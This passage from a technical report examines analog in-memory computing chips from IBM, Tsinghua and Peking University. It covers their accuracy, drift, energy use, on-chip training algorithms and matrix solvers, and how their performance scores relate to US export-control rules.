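It then sends a pulse, reads the device and adjusts the next pulse, repeating until the reading is within 5 counts of the target or it has made 30 attempts. The largest conductance of one device is 80 counts.

The circuit stores each weight in four devices, two that add to the result and two that subtract from it. If weights run from −1 to 1, it stores −0.5 as 40 counts on a subtracting device and leaves the adding devices near zero.

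This chip represents each input by how long a fixed voltage stays on, with one nanosecond for each step of an 8-bit number, whereas the crossbar in the first section used different voltages. The charge that passes through a device is conductance × voltage × time, so it represents the product of weight and input.

The currents from 256 weights add up on a shared wire, and each wire has its own converter. In the converter, an oscillator ticks faster when more current flows, and a counter counts the ticks. The final count is the dot product, as a 12-bit number.

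Everything after that is digital. Circuits beside each array convert the counts to 16-bit floating-point numbers and correct for differences between converters. They add up the partial results from the eight cores, apply the network's activation function, which here sets negative values to zero, and round the result to 8 bits for the next layer.

In the chip's fast mode, the analog multiplication takes 133 nanoseconds and the whole layer takes 1,131. The digital circuits accept a core's 256 results one at a time, at up to 400 million per second, so this step takes at least 640 nanoseconds.

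### Where the errors come from

Le Gallo and colleagues programmed random weights into all 64 cores and compared the chip's results with exact ones. With one device per weight, the chip was about as accurate as a digital chip with 3-bit weights. Using up to two devices per weight raised the accuracy to the equivalent of between 3 and 4 bits.

Most of the error with one device came from slightly wrong weights. The rest came from sources including read noise (random variation in the current each time the chip reads a device), voltage lost along the wires, and converters whose output isn't exactly proportional to the current.

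Weights also become less accurate with age, because the glassy part of the alloy slowly becomes more resistive. Engineers call this drift and describe it with a power law:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^−ν

Here G is the conductance, t₀ is the time of the first reading, and ν is the drift exponent. If every device had the same exponent, the chip could correct for drift by multiplying all its results by one factor. Suppose instead that two devices store the same weight but have exponents of 0.04 and 0.06, values chosen for illustration. Between one second and one week after programming, their conductances fall to about 59% and 45% of their starting values. A common correction factor of 1.95 then leaves the first weight 14% too large and the second 12% too small.

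Drift over a week seems manageable. Ambrogio and colleagues repeated their speech test after more than a week without reprogramming or recalibrating anything, and the share of words the system got wrong rose from 9.5% to 9.9%. They expect operators would have to reprogram the weights every few days or weeks, about as often as operators might want to update the model anyway.

Converters limit efficiency more than they limit accuracy. A converter that counts ticks needs twice as many ticks to distinguish twice as many levels, so each extra bit roughly doubles its time and energy. When random noise is the limit, each extra bit takes four times the time and energy, because halving the noise requires averaging four independent readings, and three extra bits take 64 times as much.

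Converters also occupy a lot of the chip, and *Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching* (2026) identifies them as the main contributor among the circuits around the memory. The 34-tile chip avoids some of this overhead because its tiles send each other pulses of varying length, which are converted to digital numbers only when they leave the chip. Even so, Ambrogio and colleagues report 20 TOPS per watt for the analog part of a tile and at most 12.4 for a whole chip.

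### Buying precision with devices and time

A designer can store the same weight on several devices and add their currents. The signal grows in proportion to the number of devices, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. Using four devices therefore adds about one bit of precision, and using two adds about half a bit, which is roughly what Le Gallo and colleagues measured.

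The number can instead be split into digits, but this magnifies errors in the higher digit. The 8-bit weight 183 equals 16 × 11 + 7, so one device could store the 11 and another the 7, at 4 bits each. A digital circuit would then multiply the first result by 16 and add the second, which multiplies the first device's error by 16 too. If that device is off by a single step, the weight becomes 167 or 199, an error larger than any value the second device can store. Sending an input one bit at a time has the same weakness, because errors in the most significant bits are multiplied along with the bits. Ambrogio and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution about the method, which would otherwise save time and energy.

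The 64-core chip can also run more slowly to gain precision. Its fast mode handles positive and negative weights and inputs together in one pass. Its accurate mode makes four passes, one for each combination of signs, because phase-change devices respond slightly differently when the voltage is reversed. The four passes take 520 nanoseconds and reduce the speed from 63.1 TOPS to 16.1.

Ambrogio and colleagues used a related technique on the layers most sensitive to noise. They stored a second copy of each weight with its sign reversed, multiplied this copy by the reversed input, and added the two results. This doubles the answer and cancels fixed imbalances in the surrounding circuits. For one especially sensitive layer, they also spread the matrix over more rows to average out more of the noise. This required extra digital work, which lowered the ratio of analog to digital operations in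 the whole network from 325 to 88.

IBM's speed figures count one MAC for each weight, regardless of how many devices store it or how many passes it takes. This is the stricter of the two ways of counting pulses under the US formula. It gives a more precise analog chip a lower score than a less precise one with the same number of devices.

### What the chips ran

| | 64-core chip | 34-tile chip |
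|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 14 nanometres | 14 nanometres |
| Phase-change devices | 16.8 million | About 35 million |
| Weights it can hold | 4.2 million, at four devices each | 17.8 million, at two devices each |
| Image or keyword accuracy | 92.81% on small images (digital: 93.67%) | 86.14% on spoken keywords (digital: 86.75%) |
| Largest network | Image captions, 4.1 million weights, scores about equal to digital | Speech transcription, 45 million weights on five chips, 9.26% word errors (digital: 7.45%) |
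| Speed | 63.1 TOPS fast, 16.1 accurate | About 17 TOPS at most, from its timing |
| TOPS per watt | 9.76 fast, 2.48 accurate | Up to 12.4 |

These are good results for analog hardware, but the 64-core chip's best accuracy was measured in a different mode from its best speed and efficiency. Le Gallo and colleagues ran every network in the accurate mode, so nobody has shown 92.81% accuracy at 63.1 TOPS or 9.76 TOPS per watt.

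The peak figures also leave out the digital work. With that work included, processing one input to the image layer uses 1.51 microjoules in the accurate mode, or about 0.6 TOPS per watt. Switching to the fast mode would make the analog multiplication almost four times faster but shorten the layer's total time by only a quarter. Le Gallo and colleagues propose simpler digital arithmetic, which would let the chip process more results in parallel.

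Ambrogio and colleagues describe the speech system's 9.26% word error rate as close to the digital result because the system gets about 98% as many words right as the digital version, but it also makes 24% more mistakes. They tested the five chips one after another, saving each chip's output and feeding it to the next, and an ordinary computer handled the activation functions and one small, noise-sensitive layer. The smaller keyword network ran entirely on one chip, apart from preparing the audio.

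Ambrogio and colleagues project from these measurements that a complete system would process 14 times as many speech samples per joule as the best published entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The projection includes estimated energy for digital circuits they have not built, but omits parts such as voltage regulators.

### The chips' export-control scores

It would probably be hard to argue that the 64-core chip is purely analog under the US rule. Le Gallo and colleagues call its digital circuits "digital processing units", the exact phrase in the export entry. If its analog MACs count at 8 bits, its total processing performance is 63.1 × 8, or about 505. If they don't count, its few digital multipliers would probably give it a score below 20. Both scores are under every limit in the entry. The 505 figure uses IBM's claimed peak speed, and the mode used for all the accuracy tests would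 give only 129.

A larger version could be covered fairly easily. At 3.2 times the size, about 456 square millimetres, the same design would score 1,600 with a performance density of 3.5. It would then fall in the lower tier if its maker sold it for data centres and if its analog MACs and whole area counted. The foundry rule's transistor test would still miss even a version scoring 4,800, because its memory cells would contain only about 320 million transistors, at eight per weight.

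The 34-tile chip is closer to the purely analog chip that the current rule leaves out. It has no digital cores for the work between layers, though it contains two processing elements that Ambrogio and colleagues didn't use. A strict reader could argue that these still count as digital units. The 2022 rule wouldn't have covered it either, because the chip's links carry only 4.8 gigabytes per second.

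### Language models on silicon

Language models are a harder test, partly because they are much larger. They are also transformers, which use a step called attention to compare each token with the ones before it. This step uses keys and values that are computed anew for each text.

IBM has run one transformer on an analog chip. *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model* reports a hardware test of ALBERT, a compact model that classifies text rather than generating it. The researchers programmed its 7.1 million weights into 28.3 million phase-change devices on a single 14-nanometre chip. Average accuracy on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the digital version's. ALBERT reuses the same weights in each of its 12 layers, so it does more arithmetic than its size suggests, and any error in programming a weight affects all 12 layers.

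This is an advance on the speech network because errors had to pass through 12 transformer layers without ruining the result. The model is still about 10,000 times smaller than Llama 3 70B. As of 2026, IBM does not appear to have published a run of a larger language model on analog silicon.

### Language models in simulation

Researchers have only simulated larger models, because a model with a billion weights would fill 56 of the 34-tile chips. They run the model on ordinary processors and add the errors they expect from the analog hardware.

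In one such simulation, reported in *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) retrained Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 to tolerate noise and coarse rounding. Both then performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit values between layers. Without retraining, language models perform worse on such hardware than on a digital chip with 4-bit weights.

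Retraining a large model is expensive, so another group left the analog weights alone and trained a small set of additional digital weights to compensate. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) applies this to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, again in simulation. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored 78.9% without noise and 76.2% with the simulated noise of freshly programmed phase-change devices, before any drift. In the later journal version, Li (2026) estimates that the digital additions would slow each layer by 4%.

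A multiple-choice test may understate how much noise affects analog hardware. When a model writes text, it reads its own earlier words, so one wrong token can lead to others. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, simulated this effect with noise measured on real silicon. They suggest using diffusion language models, which begin with a masked text and revise it over several rounds. More rounds reduce the errors caused by noise but take longer.

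The key-value cache is also hard to keep in phase-change memory, which is slow to program and wears out with repeated writing. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) proposes storing the cache in gain cells, tiny capacitors that a circuit can write in 10 nanoseconds. The work comes from Germany's Forschungszentrum Jülich, not IBM, and is also a simulation. In the design, one array multiplies the query by the stored keys, a simple circuit removes negative results, and a second array multiplies what remains by the stored values.

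The design stores each key and value at 3 bits. After further training, a simulated GPT-2 with 124 million weights scored close to the original on most tests. But on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, it got 27.9% right, compared with 32.6% for the original.

Leroux and colleagues calculate that their circuit would use 90,000 times less energy for attention than an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU. I would not read much into that ratio, if only because the GPU was

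 running a workload far too small to keep it busy. About two-thirds of the circuit's own energy goes to digital control and routing. The area is harder to explain away. They estimate half a square millimetre for one attention head (one of the parallel units that do the comparing) with a window of 1,024 tokens. At that density, Llama 3 70B's cache for one conversation of about 4,000 tokens would cover 2,500 square millimetres, or roughly three of the largest chips a factory can print. A conversation of 128,000 tokens would need more than a whole 300-millimetre wafer.

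Other researchers propose protecting the parts of a model that are sensitive to noise. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) shows in simulation that noise in the KV cache makes several models worse at predicting text, and proposes storing a small, influential part of the cache more precisely. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), which has IBM co-authors, keeps attention and the most noise-sensitive experts on digital circuits.

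### How many chips a 70-billion-weight model would need

The published device counts give a simple estimate of the distance to larger models:

chips needed = (weights × devices per weight) / devices per chip

| Chip | Devices per weight | Chips for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64-core chip | 4 | About 16,700 |
| 34-tile chip | 4 | About 7,900 |
| 34-tile chip | 2 | About 3,900 |

One H200 holds the same model at 16 bits per weight. The table favors the analog chips because it counts every device as working and every array as full, and it leaves no room for the cache. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) puts a current frontier model at about a trillion weights. Storing them would take about 56,000 of the 34-tile chips, even at two devices per weight.

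By operation count, however, the 16,700 64-core chips would equal 532 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 8.4 million at 505 each. The operator could make use of all that arithmetic only by keeping a great many tokens moving through the chips at once. With a single user, most chips would be idle at any moment, because a token goes through the layers in order.

The reason to build such a machine is to save energy. In the accurate mode, the 64-core chip uses about 0.8 picojoules per weight, so the matrix multiplications for one token would take about 0.06 joules. Digital processing would raise this to perhaps 0.17 joules, judging by the networks Le Gallo and colleagues measured. Reading 140 gigabytes of weights from DRAM would take 23 to 46 joules, based on the old figures that Patel and Singh report. Newer memory is more efficient, and a GPU server can share each read among a hundred users,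 so the real advantage would be far smaller. The analog estimate also excludes attention, traffic between chips and the power that idle chips draw.

### Density, noise and IBM's reply

Much of the gap is an engineering problem. Both IBM teams suggest stacking several layers of memory above the same circuits, and Ambrogio and colleagues also propose putting several chips in one package. Even with 40 layers per chip, it would take about 100 of the 34-tile chips to hold 70 billion weights. Makers of flash storage already stack hundreds of layers, but their cells don't have to produce accurate analog sums.

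Stacked layers would probably share one set of converters, so only a few could calculate at a time. This suits mixture-of-experts models, in which most experts are idle for any given token. *Efficient scaling of large language models with mixture of experts*, a 2025 simulation study from IBM, finds that such models benefit more from stacked analog memory than models that use all their weights for every token. A chip with 40 layers and one set of converters could hold 40 times as many weights as a single-layer chip with the same peak TOPS. It would be much more useful for language models, but its TPP would be the same.

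Noise is a physical obstacle that better manufacturing can reduce only so far. A weaker or shorter current uses less energy but is harder to distinguish from random fluctuations. Ambrogio and colleagues measured this trade-off on one of their chips. When they halved the time the chip spent collecting current, its efficiency rose from 12.4 to 15.4 TOPS per watt, but its word error rate rose by about one percentage point.

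IBM's developers reply that neural networks don't need much precision. *Phase change memory based hardware accelerators for deep neural networks* argues that most networks need only about 4 bits in these operations, so an analog chip can match the accuracy of software even if it remains noisy. The success of 4-bit weights on digital chips supports this, and so do the retraining simulations.

The speech network is a partial counterexample. It needed about 5.4 bits to stay within 1% of its digital accuracy, and the hardware delivered about 4.2. But Ambrogio and colleagues had not retrained it to tolerate noise, and the keyword network, which they did retrain, passed the same test. Retraining is a weaker answer for attention, because the numbers change with every token and retraining can't tune the hardware to them in advance. Most of the 2026 proposals therefore return the difficult parts to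 digital circuits, which would also make it harder for a chip's maker to claim that the chip has no digital processing unit.

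## Memristor chips from Tsinghua and Peking University

IBM's two chips run models already trained on digital computers. Training on analog hardware is harder because the weights have to keep changing, usually by very small amounts. Work from two Chinese universities bears on whether analog training could succeed. Tsinghua University has built a chip that learns in its own memory devices. Peking University has built an analog solver for matrix equations, which news reports describe as up to a thousand times faster than an Nvidia GPU.

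Both groups use memristors, mostly a kind called resistive random-access memory (RRAM or ReRAM). A voltage pulse changes how well a thin oxide layer conducts, and the layer keeps its new conductance when the power is off.

Neither university has trained anything close to a language model on its memristor hardware. Tsinghua's chip is for small devices that adapt to their owners, and Peking University's solver speeds up a calculation that language-model training mostly doesn't use.

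### What training adds to inference

To train a network, a computer runs an example forward through the layers and measures the error at the end. It then sends the error backward to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights.

A crossbar can handle the backward step with the weights it already holds. The error enters as voltages on the vertical wires, and the currents leave on the horizontal ones, the reverse of the forward step. This multiplies the error by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, as training requires.

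Adjusting the weights is the difficult part. For a single layer the rule is:

change in a weight = learning rate × error at its output × value at its input

The vertical wire in the first section has weights of 1 and 2, inputs of 0.1 and 0.2, and a result of 0.5. If the right answer is 0.6, the error is 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the weights grow by 0.01 and 0.02, and the new result is 0.505. Each weight changes by only 1%, and a device with 16 distinguishable levels can't make a change that small.

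In a full matrix, every input is multiplied by every output error, and the table of products is called an outer product. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs needs 262,144 products for each example. If a digital circuit calculates them one by one, the analog array is idle most of the time.

Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, proposed devices that would store a network's weights and update them in place. Each horizontal wire carries random pulses at a rate proportional to its input, and each vertical wire does the same for its error. A device changes only when pulses from both of its wires arrive together. If one wire pulses 50% of the time and the other 40%, their pulses coincide 20% of the time, which is the product of the two rates. The whole array updates at once, regardless of its size.

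### Why the devices resist small corrections

This scheme needs devices that move up and down by equal steps, and real ones don't. In a common model of RRAM, which Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2023), in *Fast offset corrected in-memory training*, also use, the steps shrink as a device approaches either end of its range. If weights run from −1 to 1 and δ is the step at zero, then:

- step up = δ × (1 − w)
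- step down = δ × (1 + w)

A device at 0.5 with δ = 0.05 moves up by 0.025 but down by about 0.075. One pulse in each direction therefore leaves it about 0.05 lower, when it should have returned to 0.5. Repeated pairs of pulses move it to its symmetry point, where the two steps are equal. That point differs from device to device because of small manufacturing variations.

Late in training, most corrections are noise that should average to zero. On these devices, the noise pulls every weight toward its symmetry point and gradually erases what the network has learned. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) proves that this leaves an error more training doesn't remove.

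The changes that training requires are also typically 10 to 100 times smaller than the noise in a memristor, according to Rambler's *Разработан способ обучения нейросетей на мемристорах*, a Russian news report on Chinese research. IBM's method of reading and correcting each device would be more accurate, but repeating it at every training step would take a lot of time and energy.

Training on the chip itself lets the network learn to work around faulty or slightly inaccurate devices, as *Toward memristive in-memory computing* points out. A model trained elsewhere can't adapt to a particular chip in this way.

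### Tiki-Taka and its successors

The best-known remedy is a family of algorithms called Tiki-Taka, developed at IBM. Its main idea is to collect the corrections in a separate array, so that fewer noisy pulses reach the weights. The second version, TTv2, goes through four steps:

1. For each training example, coinciding pulses add the outer product to a gradient array, A.
2. Every few examples, the chip reads one row of A and subtracts a reference array, R, which stores the symmetry point of each device in A.
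3. A digital circuit adds the difference to a running total for each weight.
4. When a total crosses a threshold, the controller sends one pulse to that weight in the main array, W, and resets the total.

The asymmetry is useful here because it makes old gradients fade. When the corrections are only noise, the devices in A drift back to their symmetry points, which count as zero after the subtraction. Rasch and colleagues report that TTv2 needs only about 15 levels per device to train a small text-prediction network to acceptable accuracy.

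TTv2's weakness is its reference array. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024) simulated a 20-by-20 array of devices with 20 levels each in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*. Plain in-memory training left weight errors above 25%, and TTv2 with perfect references reduced them to about 5%. When the references were typically off by 5% of the conductance range, the error rose to about 9%. This is a serious problem because engineers setting RRAM conductances usually miss their targets by at least 5% to 10%.

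Rasch and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique called chopping from amplifier design. The chip flips the sign of an input before adding it to A and flips the sign back when reading the result. If the true gradient is g and the reference is wrong by r, one period gives g + r and the next gives g − r. The error cancels when the two are added, leaving 2g. This version tolerates reference errors of up to about 25% of the range.

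Their other algorithm, AGAD, needs no reference array. A digital circuit averages recent readings from A and uses that average as the zero point each time the sign flips. AGAD also works with devices whose steps are nearly equal, which gives designers more materials to choose from. But it needs about three bytes of digital memory per weight, compared with one for TTv2. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, that would be 210 gigabytes, more than an H200 holds.

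Rasch and colleagues estimate that AGAD would update a 512-by-512 matrix in 62 nanoseconds per example. A method that calculates gradients digitally would take about 3,000 nanoseconds, assuming each array can use 175 billion digital operations per second.

More recent papers mostly address theory and worse devices. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025) extends the convergence proofs to devices with other step patterns. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) spreads each weight over several arrays to compensate for devices with few levels, and tests the method on image classification. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) returns to imperfect references.

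EaPU, the Chinese method that Rambler describes, leaves most weights unchanged at each step. If the desired change is smaller than a threshold set by the noise, the algorithm applies either a full threshold-sized change or none. The probability of applying the full change is proportional to the size of the desired one. A desired change of one hundredth of the threshold therefore triggers a full change about once in a hundred times, so the average change matches the desired one. In a 152-layer image network, each step rewrote only 0.86 of every thousand weights.

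### Wear

Fewer writes also make the devices last longer. RRAM tolerates a limited number of pulses before it responds weakly or stops responding, and the arrays in a Tiki-Taka chip wear at very different rates. Rasch and colleagues counted pulses while a simulated network learned to read handwritten digits. The most heavily used device in array A received 0.5 to 4 pulses per training example, while the most heavily used one in array W received at most 0.0004.

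If each of Llama 3 70B's 15 trillion training tokens counted as one example and the same rates applied, the busiest gradient device would receive between 7.5 and 60 trillion pulses, and the busiest weight device up to 6 billion. These figures could be far off, because the rates come from a digit reader, which is a poor guide to a language model. Even so, A and W seem to need different materials. With AGAD, the devices in A need to store a gradient for only 100 to 1,000 examples, so Rasch and colleagues suggest that capacitors could store it.

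### The largest networks trained this way

Most of the networks in this research are tiny and exist only in simulation. Three of Rasch and colleagues' benchmarks have between 77,000 and 235,000 weights, and a brief additional test used an image model with 4.3 million. *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators* takes measurements from real devices but simulates the 203,264-weight network they would form. Even a paper on unusually precise molecular memristors, *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026), trains its modelled devices on handwritten digits.

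Researchers have also trained networks on physical devices, at a small scale. *Efficient and self-adaptive in-situ learning in multilayer memristor neural networks* describes a network trained in memristor arrays built on top of a foundry-made chip, with the control electronics off the chip. IBM has run TTv2 on real RRAM for small tasks, although the reference values had to stay in digital memory. Rambler reports that EaPU's developers also tested it on real hardware.

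The largest case by far is a simulation from September 2026, in which Wu, Gokmen and colleagues trained language models with up to 123.6 million weights from scratch (*Making Analog Training Scale*). They used measurements of real devices to model each weight as an electrochemical device, in which ions move in and out of a layer to change its conductance.

The simulated arrays handle the forward and backward passes, while a digital processor calculates the gradients. The processor accumulates weight changes that are too small to write and sends pulses only when the total reaches one device step. It doesn't check whether each pulse had the intended effect, since any error will show up in the next training example.

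Wu and colleagues keep the gradients digital because gradients are mostly small differences between large numbers. If one example pushes a weight up by 10.0 and another pushes it down by 9.9, the correct change is 0.1, and slight rounding of those two numbers can erase it. They confirmed this in ordinary digital training, where rounding the weights or the values between layers to 8 bits did almost no harm, but rounding the gradients to 8 bits ruined the result.

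In one set of tests, the largest model reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 4.87, compared with 4.55 for digital training and about 10.8 for an older analog method. Digital training had a lower loss at every size. The paper's most encouraging result is that the analog and digital losses fell at nearly the same rate as the models grew, but Wu and colleagues ran the main experiments only once at each size. They also assumed 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters and didn't model the energy or area these would need. They claim to have shown that the algorithm works, not that the hardware would be more efficient.

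A model this size is still far from frontier use. Training it on the usual 20 or so tokens per weight would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations, or half an hour on one H200 at peak speed. Llama 3 70B took more than three million times as many operations to train.

Keeping the gradients digital also limits how much analog hardware could speed up training. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight and token, two each for the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient. Even if analog arrays did the forward and backward passes instantly, training would be at most three times faster than on the digital processor alone. AGAD avoids this limit by computing the gradients in memory, but nobody seems to have shown that it works for models as large as those of Wu and colleagues. Gokmen worked on both papers, so the disagreement isn't really between rival groups.

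This also matters for export controls because a machine built this way would contain a powerful digital processor to do a third of the training arithmetic. Officials could count that processor under the current US rule even if they ignored all the analog arrays.

### Tsinghua's learning chip

Tsinghua's Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) had a more modest goal in *Edge learning using a fully integrated neuro-inspired memristor chip*. They wanted devices such as sensors and small robots to adapt to new surroundings and owners without sending data to a server. Such a device can't carry a GPU or use much energy moving data between memory and processor.

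The chip is "fully integrated", meaning that it combines the memristor arrays with the circuits needed to run them. This is a real advance over the earlier experiment, which used outside control electronics. Zhang and colleagues call their design STELLAR. It has its own learning algorithm and a way of adjusting many conductances in parallel, and they say both should work with any type of memristor. They tested it on motion control, image classification and speech recognition.

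They report that learning on the chip uses little energy. Li's commentary on the work, *A Fully-Integrated Memristor Chip for Edge Learning* (2024), also emphasises the chip's low energy use and its ability to recognise objects against noisy backgrounds. These are sensible tests for a small device, which doesn't need to train on trillions of tokens to adjust to one user's voice. They involve far less data and far fewer weights than language-model training.

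When the paper came out, Victoria Bela reported in the South China Morning Post that the chip had not yet left the laboratory.

### Peking University's equation solver

A group at Peking University has worked on a different calculation. Given a matrix A and a vector b, its circuits find the vector x for which Ax = b. The idea goes back to *Solving matrix equations in one step with cross-point resistive arrays* (Sun, Pedretti and colleagues, 2019). They connected amplifiers to a crossbar in a feedback loop, so that the voltages change until they settle at values that represent x.

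This is fast but inaccurate. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured average errors of about 19%, or roughly 2.4 bits of precision, in their first example. To reduce the error, they have the inaccurate circuit make repeated corrections while a more exact one checks the results.

To illustrate the method with single numbers, suppose the equation is 1.1x = 1, but the crude solver can store only the leading digit of 1.1 and so divides by 1.

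- It first guesses x = 1. The exact check gives 1.1 × 1 = 1.1, which is too high by 0.1.
- The solver corrects x by −0.1, to 0.9. The check gives 0.99, which is too low by 0.01.
- It corrects x by 0.01, to 0.91. The check gives 1.001, and the next correction makes x = 0.909.

The true answer is 0.90909…, and each round adds about one correct decimal digit. In the real system, each round adds about 3 bits. The method fails if the crude matrix is too far from the true one. If the equation were 2.5x = 1 and the solver still divided by 1, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

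The final accuracy depends on the checking step, which a separate chip does with ordinary analog multiplication. Zuo and colleagues split each 12-bit number into four 3-bit pieces, stored each piece in its own device, and fed in the inputs one bit at a time. In the first example, this took 288 small multiplications and gave 1,152 numbers, all exactly right. Splitting numbers this way magnifies errors in the higher digits, as with IBM's chips. The results were still exact here because each wire adds only four small whole numbers, so the converter can distinguish the possible sums. A wire that adds 256 products would be much harder to read exactly.

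The system still uses several components rather than a single chip. An 8-by-8 memristor array, mounted on a circuit board with separate amplifiers and converters, finds a rough solution. A second chip with about a million memory cells checks it, and a personal computer controls both. Digital circuits scale the numbers and add up the pieces.

Matrices too large for the arrays have to be processed in blocks. In *BlockAMC*, Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2024) had shown how to divide one equation into smaller ones that fit. Zuo and colleagues used this method to invert a 16-by-16 matrix using 4-by-4 blocks. After ten rounds, the relative errors were around one part in ten million. This corresponds to 24-bit precision and is comparable with the 32-bit floating-point numbers that scientists commonly use.

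They also tested the solver on a problem from mobile networks. A base station with many antennas receives overlapping signals from several phones and has to solve a matrix equation to separate them. In a simulation with 128 antennas and 8 phones, the solver after three rounds made no more errors than a 32-bit digital processor. This is impressive for analog hardware, which may be much better suited to mobile networks than to AI because the matrices are small and the answers have to arrive quickly.

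### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

Soha's *Trung Quốc phát triển chip analogue nhanh gấp 1.000 lần*, a Vietnamese news report, repeats the claim that analog chips can be up to 1,000 times faster than leading digital processors such as Nvidia's H100 GPU. Zuo and colleagues measured the speed of their circuits, but the thousandfold figure is a projection for circuits they have not built.

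| | Measured | Best-case projection |
|---|---|---|
| Largest matrix solved without blocks | 4 × 4 in the timing test | 128 × 128 |
| Time for one crude solution | 120 nanoseconds | 20 nanoseconds |
| Time for one multiplication | 60 nanoseconds | 10 nanoseconds |

Zuo and colleagues project a speed about 10 times that of the digital processors, based on the measured times and a 128-by-128 problem divided into blocks for 32-by-32 arrays. Arrays large enough to avoid this division would increase the speed roughly another 10 times, and faster amplifiers would increase it 4 times. Multiplying these rounded factors gives about 400, while Zuo and colleagues give a best case of up to three orders of magnitude.

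The comparison is also with one core of an H100, which has more than 14,000 cores. A circuit 1,000 times faster than one core would be less than a tenth as fast as the whole GPU. The choice is defensible in the paper, because a core and a small analog solver are roughly similar in complexity, but the news reports left out the word "core".

Bigger solver arrays may be hard to build. All rows and columns have to be active at once, which sends large currents through the wires, and the feedback amplifies electrical noise. Zuo and colleagues think arrays of 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 are realistic in the near term, but the best case uses a 128-by-128 array.

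The figure also depends on how one counts operations. Zuo and colleagues count the operations that a digital processor would have needed for the same answer, which is about 22,000 for a 32-by-32 equation with the standard method. Counting each of the array's 1,024 devices as one MAC gives 2,048 operations. The formula that the US used in 2022 gives about 68,000, because every output depends on all 1,024 weights and 32 inputs. The highest count is 33 times the lowest, but one array that settles in 120 nanoseconds would score below 5 on any of them, so the choice has no practical effect yet.

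### What a language model could do with a solver

Language-model training consists mostly of multiplying matrices. The standard algorithms calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error, then adjust it slightly, without solving any matrix equation. Even a circuit that solved such equations instantly would therefore barely reduce the computation that training requires.

Second-order training methods are the exception. They also measure how quickly the slope changes, which lets them take longer steps where it is safe. The update is:

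new weights = old weights − learning rate × H⁻¹ × gradient

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes this curvature, and applying H⁻¹ means solving an equation like the one above. The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with 70 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10^21 entries, too many to store. Practical methods such as K-FAC, which Zuo and colleagues cite, replace it with much smaller matrices for each layer.

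The layers of Llama 3 70B are 8,192 values wide, and a matrix of that width has about 260,000 times as many entries as the one Peking University's solver inverted. By the paper's formulas, dividing it into 32-by-32 blocks would require 6,561 crude solutions per round. At 120 nanoseconds each, ten rounds would take about 8 milliseconds. But a layer's gradient is a matrix, so the solver would have to repeat this for each of 8,192 columns, which would take about a minute if it handled them one at a time. An H200 running at a tenth of its 32-bit peak could finish the same job in about 0.2 seconds.

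Many solvers working in parallel could close that gap, and training might tolerate a rougher answer that needs fewer rounds. But the curvature changes as the model learns, so the chip would have to rewrite its arrays regularly, which takes time and wears the devices. Digital methods are also reducing the need for such solvers. Muon, a newer algorithm that developers have used to train large language models, gets some of the benefit of second-order methods from ordinary matrix multiplications.

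The Peking University group has since moved closer to machine learning. According to Soha, a follow-up chip from early 2026 factorises large tables of data, and was 12 times faster and over 200 times more energy-efficient than advanced digital processors. The researchers used it to train recommendation systems on data sets about the size of Netflix's and Yahoo's. This is training in a broad sense, but it approximates a table of users and products with two smaller tables and doesn't involve a deep network.

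### Older factories and the lack of a data-centre product

The solver's memory chips came from a commercial 40-nanometre production line. The RRAM sits between two metal wiring layers above the transistors, and Zuo and colleagues say the process needs no rare materials. Chinese foundries have made 40-nanometre chips for years without the most advanced lithography machines. Because the process uses planar transistors, the US presumption about advanced foundry chips doesn't apply, and none of the chip's area counts toward performance density.

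Storage density is not the main obstacle to larger chips. Zuo and colleagues cite earlier work on the same memory that reports 15.43 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, with one cell per bit and two cells per weight, 70 billion weights would cover about 9,100 square millimetres, or 11 of the largest chips a factory can print. IBM's 64-core chip fits less than a hundredth as many devices into each square millimetre, even at 14 nanometres, partly because the converters and digital circuits share the space. Converters also dominate the area of Peking University's solver.

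If gradients have to stay digital, as Wu and colleagues argue, training hardware would need a digital processor beside the analog memory arrays. A Chinese developer could make the arrays in an older factory but would still want an advanced manufacturing process for the digital part, so export controls on chipmaking equipment would continue to limit much of the hardware.

*Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, July 2026) describes another Peking University memristor chip, which models the folded surface of the brain. Ekonomim's *Bilim insanları beyin hızında çalışabilen çip geliştirdi* gives its size as 0.28 square millimetres, again at 40 nanometres. The figure of up to 478 times compares the chip with Nvidia's A100 on this modelling task only. Intended uses include surgery and research on Alzheimer's disease. None of the accounts discussed here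 mentions a company that has announced a data-centre product based on the Tsinghua or Peking University chips.

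## Photonic processors from Lightmatter, Lightelligence and Tsinghua

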